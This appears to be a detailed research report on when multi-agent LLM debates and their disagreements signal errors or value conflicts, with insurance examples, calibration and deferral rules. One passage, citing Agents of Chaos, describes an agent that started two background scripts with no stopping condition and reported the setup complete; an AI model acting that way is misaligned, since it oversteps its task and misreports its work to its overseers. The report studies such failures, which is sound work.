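The first two columns are shares of all debates. Of the debates that ended wrong, 89.2% ran past one round, compared with 61.0% of those that ended right. The likelihood ratio is 89.2 / 61.0 = 1.46, so running past one round is only weak evidence that a debate ended wrong, despite an accuracy gap of almost 36 percentage points.

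The gap is large mainly because the one-round debates had so few wrong answers. Across all debates, 44% of answers were wrong, compared with 18% when the debate reached agreement in the first round and 54% when it ran longer. An insurer would therefore learn more from quick agreement than from its absence. The longer debates made up almost three quarters of the total, so their error rate could not be far from the average.

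These figures are slightly inconsistent. Pitre and colleagues state that 24.3% of debates ended after one round, but the table implies 26.5%. The share of wrong answers is 44.1% in the table but 48.5% by their counts, so the table may leave out some runs. Neither difference changes the conclusion.

A standard debate goes past the first round only when the agents' independent answers differ or some are missing, so the ratio of 1.46 measures first-round disagreement. It does not show that a five-round debate is more worrying than a two-round one, although 36.7% of debates ran for five rounds or more.

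### Hard questions run longer

Length could predict error across a whole record without predicting it for any particular kind of question. Suppose the insurer debates 100 simple claims and 100 difficult ones. Within each type, right and wrong answers are equally likely to come from a long debate:

| | Right answers | Of these, long debates | Wrong answers | Of these, long debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
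| Simple claims | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Difficult claims | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| All claims | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

The likelihood ratio is 1 among simple claims and among difficult claims, but 1.6 for all claims together. Debate length would help the insurer find risky claims only if the insurer had no other way to tell simple claims from difficult ones. Stopping the debates sooner would not prevent any errors.

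The real record mixes questions that differ this much in difficulty. Accuracy ranged from 5% on LiveCodeBench to 78% on HotpotQA, depending on the team and the task. Differences in difficulty could therefore account for some or all of the 1.46 ratio.

A fairer test compares debates on the same question. Pitre and colleagues assembled 152 such pairs, each with one debate that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer. A language model that was not shown the outcomes checked for three faults: agreeing too early, failing to resolve a disagreement on its merits, and failing to recover after an agent gave no answer. All three appeared about equally often in both groups, so their likelihood ratios were close to 1.

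That is very different from the comparison across questions, in which early agreement appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Comparing debates on the same question may have removed the effect of difficulty. The model also labelled the paired debates without being told which ones had failed. The published figures do not show how much each change mattered, but they weaken the case that these faults predict errors.

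Extra rounds can still do harm on some questions. On Ethics, the group abandoned a correct first-round majority in 12.3% of debates and corrected a wrong one in 3.3%. On HotpotQA, it abandoned a correct majority in 4.8% and corrected a wrong one in 24.9%. It may therefore be worth continuing a long debate about a disputed fact but not one about fairness, though the reference answers for moral questions are themselves open to dispute.

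### Oscillation

Pitre and colleagues labelled 28.7% of failed multi-round debates and 14.4% of successful ones as oscillating, a label that also covers groups that stay split. If this twofold difference were reliable, seeing oscillation in a multi-round debate would raise the estimated chance of a wrong answer from 54% to about 70%, while seeing none would lower it only to about 49%.

These percentages are only illustrative, because the labels came from two different procedures. For the failed debates, the labelling model was told that the debate had failed and asked to explain why. For a sample of 500 successful debates, it was asked to list any errors the transcript supported, without being told the outcome. A model asked to explain a failure may be more likely to describe a change of answer as instability.

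The difference in procedure also affected other results. Communication errors, such as weak reasoning that nobody challenged, appeared in 34.6% of successful debates but only 18.4% of failed ones. Pitre and colleagues attribute this surprising result mostly to the prompts and advise interpreting only large gaps. This 16-point gap is larger than the 14-point gap for oscillation.

Some teams had a supervisor that asked follow-up questions and made the final decision when necessary. On matched questions, these teams oscillated less than teams without a supervisor, but they were not wrong significantly less often. So oscillation in these debates may have been mostly a by-product of other problems.

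Detecting oscillation in a log also requires the right measure. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tracks how widely opinions are spread in each round and counts how often the spread switches between growing and shrinking. If the spread narrows, widens and narrows again, the count is two. But if two agents keep swapping the answers "pay" and "refuse", the spread never changes and the count is zero. The insurer would have to follow each agent's answers to see the swap.

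Their wider set of measures, which includes how well agents respond to each other's arguments, did correlate with correctness on questions that had a correct answer. The correlation was especially informative in debates where the first majority was wrong but the group later reached the correct answer.

### Missing answers

Pitre and colleagues sorted missing answers into blank outputs, reasoning without a final answer, and explicit format errors, and the mix differed widely between question sets. The last column shows how often an agent with no answer in one round still had none in the next:

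| | Debates with a missing answer | Blank | Reasoning but no answer | Still missing next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 25.0% | 54.2% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| HotpotQA | 39.9% | 49.8% | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| MMLU | 42.7% | 19.6% | 78.4% | 36.4% |
| Ethics | 42.8% | 43.0% | 23.5% | 48.0% |
| MuSiQue | 67.2% | 46.6% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| MedQA | 49.8% | 10.2% | 75.8% | 89.3% |

When an agent gives no answer, whether it wrote any reasoning is a poor guide to whether it will answer later. On FinQA, most missing answers were blank and three quarters of them were gone a round later, as one would expect from a temporary fault. On MedQA, most came with reasoning and almost nine in ten persisted, which looks more like settled doubt. But on MMLU, an even higher share came with reasoning, and most were gone by the next round.

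The MedQA figures may not reflect doubt. The first-round majority was right in 7% of MedQA debates, yet the final answer was right in 63%. On MMLU, the figures were 54% and 66%. Such a large jump on MedQA is hard to explain if the agents did not know the answers, since they rarely gave one in later rounds.

More likely, many agents reached an answer in their reasoning but did not mark it in a form the program could read. A moderator that read the explanations could then have picked it out at the end. This is an inference, since Pitre and colleagues classify only 9.9% of the missing medical answers as format errors, but the insurer could check it by reading twenty responses in its own logs.

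There is little evidence that a missing answer predicts an error. Failure to recover after a missing answer appeared in 23% of the failed debates, and was more common with seven agents than with fewer. But in the paired debates, which are better evidence, it was about as common when the final answer was right as when it was wrong.

### Confidence during a debate

The agents also reported how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence rose during both right and wrong debates, but it rose almost twice as much in the wrong ones:

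| | Right debates | Wrong debates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round (implied) | 87.6 | 78.9 | 8.7 |
| Final round | 93.1 | 89.3 | 3.8 |
| Increase | +5.54 | +10.49 | |

The first row is the final average minus the increase, both as reported by Pitre and colleagues. Before the agents had seen each other's answers, their average confidence was almost nine points higher in debates that went on to reach the right answer. By the end, that gap had shrunk by more than half.

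The scale could explain part of the pattern, because an agent that starts at 79 has more room to rise than one that starts at 88. Either way, the final figures are less useful to an insurer than the first-round figures, which separated the two groups better. An average of 89 for wrong answers is also far from calibrated. Averages alone do not show how many debates the insurer could sort correctly.

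Agents' confidence also rose after they changed their answers, by 10.6 points in debates that ended with the right answer and 7.4 points in debates that ended with a wrong one. An agent that sounds surer after changing its answer may therefore have moved toward either a right answer or a wrong one.

### Missing evidence

Giving the agents retrieved source material helped most. Pitre and colleagues compared debates on the same HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions with and without this material. Retrieval lowered the share of wrong answers from 74.6% to 36.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 33 to 44 percentage points.

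The questions were the same, so difficulty cannot explain the difference. Many of the original debates ended in wrong answers because the agents lacked facts that they could not get from one another. The comparison measures only wrong answers, so it does not show whether retrieval also made debates settle sooner.

Changing the team helped much less. Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and assigning roles such as "skeptic" or "verifier" had no detectable effect. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but overrode a correct minority more often (in 17.7% of debates with seven agents, compared with 11.4% with three). If the insurer's agents disagree about when a pipe began to leak, the plumber's report is likely to help more than four extra agents.

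### Warnings one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues also tested whether a program could predict the three faults one round before they began. The program, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), used only data on the agents' answers and confidence, such as how evenly the agents were split and how many had changed sides, not their arguments. They tested it on the 304 paired debates, and when testing it on a debate, they excluded both debates on that question from the training data.

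| Fault | Debates with the fault | Warnings that were right | Faults caught in advance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed too early | 44% | 60% | 69% | 0.75 |
| Disagreement left unresolved | 45% | 52% | 70% | 0.78 |
| No recovery after a missing answer | 31% | 88% | 74% | 0.96 |

A warning of an unresolved disagreement raised the chance of the fault only slightly, from the base rate of 45% to 52%. A much simpler program that used the round number, the number of different answers and whether the agents were split had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78. A few obvious features therefore contained most of the available information about the first two faults.

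The third fault is easy to predict because it can only follow a missing answer. A rule that warned whenever an agent failed to answer was right 74% of the time and caught 92% of the cases.

None of these figures measures how well the program predicts wrong answers. The faults appeared about equally often in right and wrong debates, so even perfect warnings of them would have been little help in predicting which debates would end in a wrong answer. The labels are also uncertain. When a model labelled early agreement in two runs with nearly identical definitions, its labels differed for almost a fifth of the debates.

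### Agents that keep working

Agents that use tools can repeat themselves hundreds of times, unlike agents in a debate limited to five rounds. Records of their work show two related faults, repeating a step without progress and failing to notice when to stop. Both appear in MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems from researchers at UC Berkeley. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations, puts repeated steps at 15.7% and missed stopping conditions at 12.4%.

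Repetition did not indicate failure in those investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, a likelihood ratio for failure of about 0.8. But in the writing tasks with exact feedback, models that repeated old drafts rarely succeeded, possibly because rerunning a search can be a sensible check, while resubmitting a rejected draft cannot help.

Running out of rounds was also an uncommon cause of failure in three systems described in *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026). It accounted for 17.24% of failures in a code-writing system, 5.26% in one that diagnoses faults in computer services, and none in one that repairs software. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 29, 19 and 39 failures, so the 17.24% may represent five cases.

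Such counts also depend on which categories are used. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub and found that 63% did not match any type in MAST. An insurer that sorted its incidents only by MAST could miss faults in the software around the models.

Agent software sometimes has no effective limit on how long it runs. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool indefinitely. They confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the projects scanned. Fourteen were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. In 26 cases, the loop stopped only if the model's output told it to.

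In one NVIDIA example, the program responded to an empty or malformed reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again, with no limit on attempts. If the model kept returning empty replies, the loop could run long even on an easy question.

A limit can also be in the wrong place. If the insurer allows five rounds per debate but a checking program sends every rejected verdict back for a new debate, the system as a whole has no limit. Hou and colleagues examined code and did not observe the loops running, so they could count the projects with this weakness but not measure how often it causes trouble.

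*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent was reconciling a ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value and a formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour and running up a bill of about $50,000. No attacker was involved, and nothing in the program made the agent stop or ask for help.

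Records of apparently endless conversations need careful reading. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes attempts to draw agents into infinite loops. One agent, asked to keep checking for recently modified files until nothing had changed, stopped sensibly. When asked to monitor a file that each check would modify, the agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another incident, two agents seemed unable to stop talking to each other, but a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them continue.

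## Comparisons with disagreement among people

When a claim depends on how lenient to be with a customer who reported late, an insurer has no right answer to measure its models' errors against. For such questions, researchers check whether AI agents disagree about the same cases as people do. If they do, the insurer could take disagreement among the agents as a warning that reasonable people would object to either decision.

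Two insurance adjusters can disagree about a claim without either being uncertain. Both may know every fact, yet one may be certain that the company should pay and the other that it should refuse. If one verdict is morally right whatever anyone thinks, one adjuster is mistaken, but none of the experiments can test that. A manager who doesn't know which adjuster will get the file is uncertain about the outcome, but more facts about the claim, such as a plumber's report, wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

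### Uncertainty within agents and between them

The usual formula for a panel's uncertainty divides it into two parts. Let *pᵢ* be agent *i*'s probabilities for the possible verdicts, *p̄* their average over all agents, and *H* the entropy:

*H*(*p̄*) = average of *H*(*pᵢ*) + disagreement between agents

The first part is how uncertain the agents are individually, on average. The second is whatever remains, and it is zero only if all agents give the same probabilities. Three pairs of agents can have the same total, in nats, for different reasons:

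| Chance of "pay", agents 1 and 2 | Total | Within agents | Between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Researchers usually treat the part within agents as aleatoric and the part between agents as epistemic, which implies that better models or more information could remove the second part. Wawer and Chudziak point out that this may be wrong when values are involved. In the last row, one agent could have misread the date of the leak, or the two could agree on every fact and differ about leniency. A better model would resolve the factual disagreement but not the one about leniency, and the formula cannot distinguish them because its only inputs are probabilities. The first row is ambiguous too, since an agent torn between leniency and consistency would also answer 0.5.

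If each agent gives one verdict and no probability, the measured uncertainty within agents is automatically zero, and all the uncertainty appears to lie between them. To estimate both parts, the insurer would have to ask each agent several times.

### Similar reasons, opposite verdicts

Wawer and Chudziak looked for the missing information in the agents' written reasons. Five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano decided whether to keep or remove 1,000 comments from a hate-speech collection that preserves every human annotator's rating. Each copy's prompt emphasised a different concern: preventing harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy answered once, without seeing the other answers.

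An embedding model then measured how similar the five sets of reasons were. Verdicts counted as the same if at least four of the five agents agreed. This gives four states, shown here with the number of comments and the average human disagreement, which is the spread of the annotators' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Similar reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 41 comments, 0.59 | 197 comments, 0.34 |
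| Opposite verdicts | 127 comments, 0.81 | 635 comments, 0.73 |

People disagreed most about the comments for which the agents gave similar reasons but opposite verdicts. Wawer and Chudziak interpret this pattern as a possible conflict of values. If the agents describe a comment in the same way, they presumably agree about what it says, so they must differ in how they weigh the considerations. In their example, a comment complained that "these people" were destroying everything "we" had built. The agents all noticed the reference to a group, the degrading language and the political context, but the harm and community agents voted to remove the comment, while the free-expression and legal agents voted to keep it.

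They also tested how well the four states and other signals ranked contested comments, meaning the quarter with the most human disagreement, above the rest:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four states | 0.72 |
| Dissimilarity of reasons | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 |
| Entropy of the five votes | 0.66 |
| Self-consistency | 0.64 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 |

A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement reached 0.73. With 1,000 comments, each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The four states also did better than dissimilarity of reasons when Wawer and Chudziak replaced GPT-5.4-Nano with Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3.

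Most of the separation came from the verdicts. Average human disagreement was 0.38 when the agents agreed and 0.74 when they didn't. Among comments with opposite verdicts, similar reasons raised it only from 0.73 to 0.81. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) describes an earlier version of the experiment with 600 comments, in which the corresponding rise was from 0.75 to 0.78. In that version, 40% of the comments flagged by the four states were contested, compared with 33% for random flagging, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

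### Is it really a conflict of values?

The distinction matters because Wawer and Chudziak would send a split case to a person when the reasons are similar, but look for more context or run another round when the reasons differ. Human disagreement was high in both kinds of split, so it cannot confirm that this is the right division. A more direct test would be to supply the missing context and see whether it resolves only the disagreements with different reasons.

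Similar text is also weak evidence of shared understanding. "The leak was sudden" and "the leak was not sudden" use almost the same words, and an embedding model may score them as close. The results also suggest that the similarity score is hard to interpret. Averaged over all verdicts, human disagreement was higher for comments with similar reasons (0.76) than for those with different reasons (0.64). Yet dissimilarity of reasons, used alone, was a fairly good sign of human disagreement. Both findings can be true only if the relationship between similarity and disagreement changes direction somewhere along the scale.

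Models may also give similar reasons out of habit. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time. For one group of cases, people and models that judged an action wrong also chose which of ten principles it violated, such as honesty or respect. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap was 0.69 among these three models, 0.42 among people, and 0.35 between models and people. Five copies of one model might therefore produce similar reasons even if they read a case differently. Machidon and colleagues add that stated reasons are not evidence of what caused a verdict.

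The conflict in the hate-speech experiment also came largely from the prompts. When all five copies had the same prompt, the four states lost their advantage over dissimilarity of reasons. An agent told to protect free expression will tend to keep a comment that an agent told to prevent harm will remove. The panel therefore tests whether the verdict depends on which concern comes first, which is still useful. An insurer could run a "strict" and a "lenient" prompt on each claim and see which answers change. It should not assume that the two prompts represent its customers, because *Bridging the Gap* (2025) found that models prompted with multiple perspectives struggled to reproduce disagreement among individual annotators.

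The human ratings are also an imperfect target. Annotators may disagree because their values conflict, but also because a comment is unclear, its context is missing or someone rated it carelessly. In the example, nobody could tell who "these people" were. Finally, the agents never revised their answers, so the experiment measured first-round disagreement and cannot show which disagreements would have remained after a debate.

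### Do models split where people split?

The broadest evidence that they do comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. The three of them and 13 models classified the same texts with the same written rules. They measured disagreement among the models as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that gave a text the label. This is the chance that two random draws from the 13 verdicts will differ:

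| | People unanimous | People split |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which people agreed more | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Tasks on which people agreed less | 8.5% | 23.9% |

Models therefore disagreed about three times as much on the texts that divided people. Most models were also more likely to change their answers on those texts when the prompt changed slightly. This supports the earlier caution that sensitivity to the prompt does not by itself prove that the process is faulty.

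Many of these disagreements may have little to do with values. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose for most of the recent models too. Two of the smaller models got worse, perhaps because the longer rules were harder to follow. The insurer could do the same by defining "late". But a definition can also end a conflict of values by deciding it in advance, so higher agreement doesn't prove that the original disagreement was only confusion.

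Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that language models came close to the split in human moral judgments when people largely agreed, but not when people were divided. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with an average of 32 human judgments for each, and asked each model for the same number. Where people split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. If people were split exactly evenly, a model that far off would give the same verdict about 84% of the time. Combining several models reduced the difference only to about 30 points.

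These two findings are compatible because a signal can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Models disagree more on contested questions, so their disagreement helps rank questions by how contested they are. But models disagree much less than people do. Even on the texts that divided the three political scientists, the models' average disagreement was about what an 11–2 vote would give. If nine in ten of the models' votes are for "pay", an insurer shouldn't conclude that nine in ten customers would think payment fair.

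The models' reasons also covered a narrower range of values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of value mentions in the models' reasons and 35.2% in people's. The size of the gap may differ for current systems or an insurer's customers, because Russo and colleagues used older models such as GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, and people who comment on Reddit are not a cross-section of the public.

The answer format may explain part of the difference, because those models had to choose between two verdicts. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could also answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". They tended to choose that option on the aspects of a case where human annotators hesitated. For most models, the most common mismatch with an individual annotator was that the person took a side and the model did not. Adding a third option to "pay" and "refuse" might therefore reveal doubt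 that a forced choice hides.

Results for other tasks are also mixed. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote longer reasoning for content-moderation choices that people found hard. But *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that models matched human labels for emotions better than they matched human uncertainty about them.

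### Moral debates over several rounds

To see which moral disagreements last, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran debates on 1,000 dilemmas from the same forum. They chose the ones that had most divided its users. Two models at a time assigned blame, using five possible verdicts, and revised their answers for up to four rounds. These are the results for GPT-4.1 when both models answered at the same time:

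| GPT-4.1 debating with | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed in round one | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Agreed later | 24.5% | 29.0% |
| Never agreed | 9.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| The other model changed its first verdict | 28.2% | 41.2% |

The models immediately agreed on more than half the dilemmas, although people had argued over all of them. Of the debates that began with a disagreement, 28% of those with Claude and 38% of those with Gemini never settled.

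Nearly all the agreement reached after the first round came from GPT-4.1's opponent changing its verdict. Of the 1,000 debates with Gemini, 290 reached agreement after the first round, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six. Two models that changed their verdicts as rarely as GPT-4.1 would have left many more splits on the same dilemmas. GPT-4.1 conformed readily when the models took turns and could see the verdicts already given in that round, so its firmness in the first set-up was not a fixed commitment to its values.

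Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had another model list the values in each explanation. In debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in debates that never settled. This fits the idea that lasting splits reflect different values. The same pattern could appear if a model first changed its verdict and then wrote reasons to suit the new one, as Batra and colleagues found in many of their debates.

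A protocol can also produce agreement on an action without any agreement on values. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents represented different people affected by an ethical decision. After three rounds over a fixed list of actions, only 6% of debates had reached full consensus. When the agents saw a combined proposal, each asked for a different change. A moderator merged those changes into one proposal and required each agent to accept or reject it. All the agents accepted in 78 of 82 debates. The forced choice may have pushed some of them to accept, but the final proposal included nearly every change they had asked for, so it may also have been a reasonable compromise.

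### Reflection with more than one end point

Such splits might persist even after long reflection by the agents or the people they serve. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes how a hypothetical, extremely powerful AI should act given that possibility. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act where those extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, and keep options open where they did not converge. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so the method differs from a simple majority vote.

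Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways the extrapolation can fail. "Spread" means it has several possible outcomes, like runs of a debate that end in different places. "Muddle" means a wish contradicts itself, as when someone wants a banana only while they don't have one, which resembles oscillation. If spread and muddle become too great, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself or shut down safely, rather than guess. The programmer is there to keep a failure from doing harm. Yudkowsky does not think programmers have better values than anyone else, and he presented the whole proposal as provisional.

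In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) questions whether reflection would lead even one person to a single set of values. Reading the same books or having the same experiences in a different order might lead someone to different values. As with Pólya's urn, the person's values could settle under any order, but this would not show that they were the right ones.

Carlsmith argues that there may be no neutral way to choose the best method of reflection, so it may not help to say that only the best method counts. If the facts alone do not determine what is valuable, they can't determine how to weigh simple principles against strong intuitions either. A person's present views may conflict or be mistaken, and appealing to the views they would have after ideal reflection is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. It is also not enough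 that people would endorse a method after going through it, since successfully brainwashed people would endorse brainwashing too.

Different methods of idealisation might still converge, and Carlsmith allows that even partial agreement can be useful. For example, all of someone's plausible idealised selves might reject a life devoted to eating bricks but disagree about what to do instead. Where they disagree, he argues, people have to choose what to value, because there may be no answer to discover.

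### Deciding without agreement

Waiting for convergence also has consequences. People keep reading a comment that stays online during a review, and to a customer with a flooded kitchen, a pending claim feels much like a refusal. Passing the question to people doesn't avoid the problem, since someone must choose whom to ask and how to combine their answers. Yudkowsky accepts this: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

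More deliberation cannot give the agents the authority to make that choice, but it can narrow what remains to be decided. If the agents given the strict and lenient prompts agree that the insurer should pay at least part of the claim, and disagree only about whether to pay all of it, the insurer can pay the undisputed part now. Someone responsible for claims policy can then decide whether to pay the rest and apply the same rule to the next customer who reports late.

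## Tests of rules for answering, continuing or deferring

When a claim has a right answer, the insurer can compare the cost of acting on the AI's decision with the cost of asking a person. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. Such a system should reject a case when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of rejection. For an insurer, rejection means giving the claim to an adjuster who may also get it wrong, so the adjuster's expected mistakes belong in the cost. The system should defer when

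*pL* > *r* + *hL*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong about this claim, *h* is the chance that the reviewer is wrong about it, *L* is the cost of a wrong decision and *r* is the cost of a review. Dividing by *L* gives *p* − *h* > *r*/*L*. Deferral therefore pays only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI by a margin that grows with the price of a review.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $2,000 and a review costs $100, including the delay, so *r*/*L* is 0.05. If the reviewer never errs, the insurer should defer any claim on which the AI has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, that threshold rises to 15%. A claim on which the AI has a 43% chance of error and the reviewer a 40% chance isn't worth deferring, because review would lower the chance of error by only 3 percentage points.

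Both probabilities refer to the specific claim being decided, so the insurer can't use an adjuster's accuracy on ordinary claims as *h*. The formula also needs a calibrated *p*. But if the insurer can review only 50 claims a day, and its reviewers are about equally accurate on every claim, a good ranking of the claims is enough to choose which ones to review.

### From a debate to a shortlist

A unanimous verdict does not give the insurer a value for *p*. Conformal Social Choice, the method that *From Debate to Decision* introduces, replaces the verdict with a shortlist of answers and acts only if the shortlist has one entry. Applied to insurance claims, it would work like this:

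1. In each round of the debate, every agent writes down a probability for every possible answer.
2. A program averages the agents' probabilities, giving each agent the same weight. Suppose the averages are 0.70 for paying in full, 0.20 for paying for repairs only and 0.10 for refusing.
3. Before it handles new claims, the insurer runs the same debate on old claims with known right outcomes. It scores each old claim as one minus the averaged probability of the right outcome, so a high score means that the panel almost dismissed the right answer. With 99 old claims and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.88.
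4. For the new claim, the program keeps every answer with an averaged probability of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. Here it keeps both kinds of payment and drops the refusal.
5. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, an adjuster chooses with the shortlist in hand. If none remains, the adjuster starts from scratch.

With *n* old claims and a tolerated miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

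The method guarantees that the shortlist includes the right answer 95% of the time, as long as the new claim is drawn from the same population as the old ones. The right answer's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99 scores, and the right answer is on the shortlist whenever its score is among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities make the shortlists longer.

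The experiments used four-round debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The main dataset was 8,312 multiple-choice questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro, most with ten options. The researchers used half the questions for calibration and half for testing, with a separate cut-off for each subject and round. Across 20 random splits with a 95% target, average coverage (how often the shortlist included the right answer) was between 94.4% and 95.6% in every subject and round.

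### What the guarantee leaves out

Coverage is the share of questions whose shortlist includes the right answer, so 95% coverage does not mean that 95% of automatic decisions are correct. In the final round, 96.4% of the law shortlists included the right answer, largely because they kept 6.9 options on average. The published counts imply that only about 18 of the unanimous law answers had a shortlist of one, and about 4 of those were wrong.

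The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance. A system that stops at the first round with a single candidate has several chances to end up with a wrong one. If the shortlist misses the right answer 5% of the time in each of four rounds, as many as 20% of questions could have a miss in at least one round. Actual results were better than this worst case. Among questions that reached a single candidate before the final round, accuracy ranged from 90.0% to 96.8% across subjects. Stopping at the first unanimous answer gave accuracy between 67.9% and 94.9%.

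The shortlist rule was more accurate because it answered fewer questions. By the end of the debate, it had answered 98.2% of the mathematics questions but only 6.2% of the law questions. Its 90.0% accuracy in law before the final round was based on 27 right answers out of 30.

Future claims must also resemble the calibration claims. If the insurer starts covering a new kind of building or replaces one of its models, it has to calibrate again and should check coverage on fresh cases. When the researchers replaced Qwen with Amazon Nova Pro and recalibrated, physics coverage was 90.5% to 92.6%, below the 95% target.

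Requiring 99% coverage to fix these problems made the shortlists almost useless, and debate usually made them longer. In psychology, the average shortlist grew from 6.0 options in the first round to 8.7 in the last. As agents converge on a wrong answer, they give the right one a probability near zero, so a cut-off that covers these cases has to admit answers that the panel has almost ruled out.

### Simpler thresholds

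The shortlist method was barely better at catching errors than much simpler rules. The comparison covers the 4,020 test questions on which the agents were unanimous after four rounds. They were wrong on 586 of these. One simple rule flagged an answer if its averaged probability was below 0.95. The two tuned rules used cut-offs chosen to give 95% accuracy on the calibration questions they answered.

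| Rule | Wrong consensus flagged | Right consensus flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist with more than one answer | 81.9% | 31.9% | 2.6 |
| Top probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% | 3.0 |
| Top probability below a tuned cut-off | 79.7% | 33.5% | 2.4 |
| Entropy above a tuned cut-off | 80.0% | 35.1% | 2.3 |

The fixed cut-off of 0.95 needed no calibration data and had the best likelihood ratio. It caught 15 fewer errors than the shortlist rule but flagged about 175 fewer right answers. *From Debate to Decision* accepts that the simple rules are competitive, but argues that its method has the advantages of the coverage guarantee and the shortlist. A shortlist can save a reviewer time when there are ten options, but a shortlist of both "pay" and "refuse" doesn't help an adjuster who has only those two options.

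The ratios also vary widely by subject. In physics, the shortlist rule flagged 70.7% of wrong unanimous answers and 8.4% of right ones, a ratio of 8.4. In law, it flagged nearly all unanimous answers, 97.5% of the wrong ones and 95.9% of the right ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of an error. Interpreting an insurance policy is closer to law than to physics, so the pooled ratios may overstate how well flags identify errors in insurance claims.

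### Three rules on the same questions

The published counts also allow a comparison with rules that use only the agents' votes. The paper does not report this comparison, so the figures below are approximate calculations from its counts for all 4,158 test questions. An extra row shows the fixed cut-off.

| Rule | Questions deferred | Answered by AI | Wrong AI answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
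| Defer final splits only | 138 | 4,020 | 586 | 14.6% |
| Defer first-round disagreement | 1,963 | 2,195 | about 117 | 5.3% |
| Defer unless the final shortlist has one answer | about 1,713 | about 2,445 | about 106 | 4.3% |
| Defer if the final top probability is below 0.95 | about 1,523 | about 2,635 | about 121 | 4.6% |

The calculation assumes that all 138 final splits began as disagreements, that first-round agreement lasted through the debate, and that the shortlist rule would have deferred every final split. The fixed cut-off would always defer them, because a dissenting agent gives the leading answer a probability of at most 0.5, so the average over three agents is at most 0.83.

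Checking for disagreement only at the end of the debate misses most of the warning from initial disagreement. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. On 469 of these, they conformed and reached a wrong consensus, so a rule that defers only when agents still disagree at the end would send none of those 469 to a person.

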